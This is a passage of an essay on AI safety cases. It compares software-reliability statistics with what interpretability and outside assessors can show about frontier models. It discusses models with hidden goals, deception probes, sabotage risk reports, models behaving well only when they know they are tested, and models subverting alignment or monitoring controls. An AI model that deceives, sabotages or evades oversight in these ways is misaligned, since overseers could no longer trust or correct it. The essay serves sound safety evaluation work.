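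This is about 1.14 million years. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for a single failure, and they would need several for a reliable estimate. Fixing faults along the way doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining faults are the rarest. For one program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six faults and estimated that finding the last one that mattered would take about 340,000 years.

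Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what engineers can conclude from a test with no failures. If they knew nothing about the program beforehand and it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and about a 1 in a million chance of running another billion. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also describes ultra-high reliability as hard to demonstrate this way.

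Developers can test many copies of a language model in parallel, but heavier use also means they need more tests. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that a model used a billion times a day will fail less than once every ten years on average. By the rule of three, it would need about 30 years' worth of tests without a failure. That is about 11 trillion tests, and a person or a system would have to judge every answer.

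The company could make the task much easier by limiting how many high-stakes decisions the model makes. If it makes only 1,000 a year, 300,000 clean tests would be enough to expect fewer than one failure a century, as long as the test cases resemble the real decisions. Butler and Finelli give a similar example, in which cutting the input rate from 10 a second to one a month reduces the expected test time from 1.14 million years to 16 days, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test.

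### What an explanation could add to a test

Engineers don't have to start from ignorance. In the simplest version of the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, prior knowledge counts as $b$ extra hours of clean testing:

$$\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}$$

Suppose a team tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to be 50% confident that it will run for another million hours without a failure. Then $b$ has to be 999,000 hours, so nearly all the confidence comes from what the team knew before the test.

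A good mechanistic explanation might supply this knowledge. An engineer who knew why a model behaved well, and what would make it stop, could reasonably have more confidence in it than its test record alone would justify. This is probably the most valuable contribution an explanation could make to a safety case. But the explanation would have to substitute for the 999,000 hours, and nobody has a way to convert a score such as 95% of the loss recovered into hours of clean testing.

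Engineers in other fields can sometimes get this confidence by building a system to survive worse conditions than it will face. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is hard with software, because specific combinations of events cause its failures and there is usually no single stress to guard against. They don't expect proofs to remove the problem either, because a proof may contain mistakes, and its formal description of the product and its surroundings may not match the real ones. Combining a failure-free test with a good record on similar products gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

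### Matching claims to evidence

A safety team should therefore choose its standard based on the claim it wants to make. The table covers four claims a safety case might include.

| Claim | Standard | Evidence required | Available for a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This behaviour has this cause" | Typical-case | Interventions on the supposed cause over stated inputs, with tests of rival explanations | Sometimes, for particular behaviours |
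| "The failure rate is below $p$ on these inputs" | A bound on probability | Enough representative samples, or a mechanistic estimate checked against known rates | By sampling if $p$ is large enough; no mechanistic method yet |
| "No input in this domain causes failure" | Worst-case | A precise definition of failure and a proof that covers every input | No; proofs exist only for very small networks or narrow domains |
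| "The model has no hidden goal" | Worst-case over the model's parts | An explanation complete enough to exclude such a goal, including one made of harmless parts | No; a clean audit only makes a hidden goal less likely |

Interpretability can already help with claims about what causes a model's behavior. For example, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested gave Anthropic evidence about why the model had seemed so well behaved, but it did not provide an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

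Even a modest claim about an internal signal needs a fair comparison. *ObserverBench* (2026) recommends four checks. Researchers should first check whether the model's outputs already contain the information, and then whether a classifier that reads only the input does as well as a probe that reads the model's internals. Next, they should test whether the signal persists when nobody asks the model for a verdict, because asking may create it. Finally, they should test the signal under the conditions of its planned use, including how often attacks occur and how many alarms people can investigate. A probe that passes all four checks is useful, but *ObserverBench* warns that passing doesn't by itself establish deception or intent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats beating methods that ignore a model's internals as a current research problem.

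The last two claims in the table are easy to confuse. A model might have a hidden goal but be unable to cause failure in a narrow domain, and it could also fail by accident without having such a goal. A developer with a strong control argument may therefore not need to show that the model has no hidden goal, which is the hardest of the four claims to support.

### What developers and assessors do now

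In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot safety case about the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work. It rated the risk "very low but not fully negligible" and said it knew of no complete case of this kind from another frontier developer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and considered nine routes to catastrophe. The talk also describes the usual division into capability, alignment and control as inadequate for today's models. They can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them, so a developer can't rely on inability alone.

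The evaluator METR reviewed the report and found its evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete. It has since reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted version. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR based its assessment on evaluations, information from the companies, a red-teaming exercise, system cards and other publications.

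Anthropic's system cards have mostly used evidence from model internals to check or qualify behavioural results, as the Claude Mythos 5 card did. This is a reasonable use of imperfect tools, but it is a much smaller role than the 2023 policy described.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 and describes their work as complementing its own safety cases. They will examine different things:

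- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it wants to know how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
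- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will study whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It also plans to assess the monitors.

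Goodfire is the only one of the four whose published assignment centres on model internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That work may still make the models safer, but helping researchers debug a training run doesn't provide an independent judgement that the model is safe.

*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that developers must be able to make four claims, which together resemble a safety case: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests suggest no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the model's reasoning would reveal an attempt. None of these requires a complete explanation of the model. The claim about internal use concerns a limited number of past events, so investigators could check it with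 complete records and a reliable detector. The claim about reasoning may increasingly need evidence from the model's internals as written reasoning becomes less informative.

The assessors' access is also limited. According to Mowshowitz, it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which a six-week pilot can't provide.

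### Is it reasonable to demand the worst case?

If developers reject explanations that can't rule out rare failures, they may have only behavioural tests left, which Barez and colleagues don't consider robust to deceptive alignment. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that developers may be able to catch and correct misalignment even if they can't solve alignment. Someone who takes this view would judge a check of a model's internals by what it adds to other checks.

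Suppose there is an 8.2% chance that a model is deceptive after a clean behavioural audit. If a check of the model's internals would independently flag 40% of deceptive models and no honest ones, a clean result on that check lowers the chance to about 5.1%. The check therefore provides useful evidence even though it misses 60% of deceptive models. But a company that accepts no more than a 0.1% chance of deception still couldn't release the model on this evidence.

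Safety engineers have long faced this problem, and they don't assume that the best available evidence is good enough. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers had no way to validate ultra-high dependability in complex software and had to allow for this in their practice. One way to do so is to design the larger system so that it doesn't depend on any one program being that reliable. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the finished model and want them to cover its whole life, from the choice of training methods to its retirement.

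Safety cases can also become exercises in persuasion. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only rubber-stamp a decision, and report that Ryan Greenblatt would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. A vague interpretability result, such as "we found no deception features", is easy to misuse in this way.

Requiring an explanation to hold in the worst case is reasonable when a developer makes a worst-case claim, or when a decision would be safe only if such a claim were true. It is unreasonable to disregard all evidence that falls short of that standard. In the coding example, the probe might justify letting the model write code that people review before it runs, but not letting it rewrite the monitoring system unsupervised, because a single missed failure there could disable the safeguard against later failures.
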